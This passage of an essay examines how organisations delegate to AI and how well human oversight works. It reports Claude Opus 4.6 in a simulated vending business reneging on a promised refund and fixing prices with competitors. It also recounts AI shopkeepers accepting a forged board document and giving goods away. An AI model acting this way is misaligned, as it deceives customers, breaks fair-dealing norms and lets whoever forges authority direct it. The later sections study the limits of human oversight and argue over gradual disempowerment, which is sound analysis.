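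In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and stricter procedures largely ended the loss-making weeks. Requiring the shopkeeper to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped a good deal. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped less. It approved the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, so its approval was mostly a formality.

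The *Wall Street Journal* had a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025. A reporter took control of the business with a forged document in which the company's board suspended the AI chief executive's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Neither AI could tell who really held authority over the business, so both accepted the document, and the machine started giving its goods away.

In February 2026, Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance over a simulated year of running a vending machine. It turned \$500 into about \$8,000 on average, more than any earlier model. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and in a version with competitors it agreed prices with them. The model therefore decided how the business treated customers and competitors, although people had set its goal. An owner who looked only at the balance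 would have had no reason to object. This was a simulation with a blunt instruction, and stronger models have come out since.

### Taking advice and overruling it

Most organisations let AI advise and leave the decision with a person, but advice doesn't help everyone equally. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues gave a random selection from 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser they could consult by text message. The adviser had no effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15% in revenue and profit, while those doing badly lost about 8%. All of them could reject the advice, but that right was of little use to the struggling owners, who most needed to know when to use it.

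Managers can also become too sure of themselves. In a study by Parra-Moyano and colleagues, described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of the managers who had talked to each other. The task concerned one company's shares, so the size of the effect may be different for other decisions.

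How often people overrule a machine does not by itself show whether they are in control. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. The approved actions may have been fine, or users may have approved them without reading. The time people spend on each decision can help distinguish the two. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims that they refused with the help of an automated system. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' medical files in that time.

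A better test is to give people advice that the researchers know is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%. The radiologists could see the scans and had full authority to disagree, but the AI's suggestion still changed what many of them concluded.

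Overruling an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, while the other 10% made more accurate ones. An organisation that wants people to have real authority therefore has to find out who uses it well. Accuracy is only part of that, because a judge may be weighing something the algorithm leaves out.

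People can also lose some of their ability to decide without the machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI did cause it, keeping doctors in charge may become a weaker safeguard after a few years.

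People who use AI agents are moving from approving each step in advance to watching for trouble and intervening when they see it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

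This resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the agent goes ahead and the principal can stop him later at a cost. If stopping him costs the principal 30, she leaves alone anything that does less than 30 worth of harm. If 1,000 departures from her wishes each cost her 10, she loses 10,000 in total, but none is worth stopping individually. She also has to intervene in time, and Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn in *The accountability vacuum* that agents can act faster than their overseers can intercept them.

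### Losing control without deciding to

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this worry from single organisations to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so these groups have some power even when nobody consults them. That need weakens as AI takes over the work. Kulveit and his co-authors compare the result to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments can often neglect their citizens.

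This can happen without any AI rebelling or anyone wanting it. In the checking example, when a firm's software is wrong 1% of the time, a check costs the firm 3 and brings it a benefit of 1, so dropping the check saves 2 per decision. Suppose the checks also keep people able to understand and correct the industry, and that this is worth 4 per decision to the public. The total benefit of a check is then 5, which exceeds its cost, but the firm still gets only 1. If competition has cut profit margins to 1 per decision, a firm that keeps checking will lose money at its rivals' prices. Every firm therefore stops checking, even though all their customers might have voted to keep the checks.

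Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another. Firms that depend less on people can use their wealth to influence laws, which may then make it easier to replace people elsewhere. Even if people originally set the objectives and limits of every AI system, as Medsker and Virmani insist, nobody may have chosen what the systems do together.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that this could go very far if developers learn to make AI systems that reliably do what their users intend, at little extra cost. People would then have capable AI advisers, who could warn them that they were losing control and help them prevent it. This is a strong reply to the idea that people would lose power without noticing. It is a weaker reply to the concern about competition between firms, because an honest adviser might tell each firm to drop its checks. Advisers could also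 help the firms negotiate an agreement to keep those checks, as in the example of the neighbours' garden, where easier bargaining made it worthwhile to get everyone's consent. It is less certain that people with little money or influence would be included in the negotiations.

Others point out that people can keep power without working. Pensioners do no paid work, but they own property, vote and have a good deal of influence in most democracies. If machines did all the work, people could live on what the machines earned, as shareholders do now. Defenders of the argument reply that property and votes have value only while a state enforces them. Pensioners live in states that still depend on their children's labour, so their example doesn't show what would happen if the state needed nobody's labour.

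In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture of competition. They expect AI to spread slowly through organisations, and much of people's work to become controlling AI. They argue that firms that can't control their systems tend to suffer for it, and cite self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo outlasted rivals that had serious accidents. Their argument holds when the harm is visible and the firm suffers the consequences. A crash makes the news, but the health algorithm's mistake was discovered only when outsiders looked for it.

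If the law requires all firms to check their AI systems' decisions, no firm is at a disadvantage for checking. The law would need to require people to read some of the cases, such as a random sample with published error rates, and require people outside the firm to review the objective periodically. The AI Act's requirement that people be able to override a system is not enough by itself, because a firm could comply and still give its overseers too little time to read the cases.
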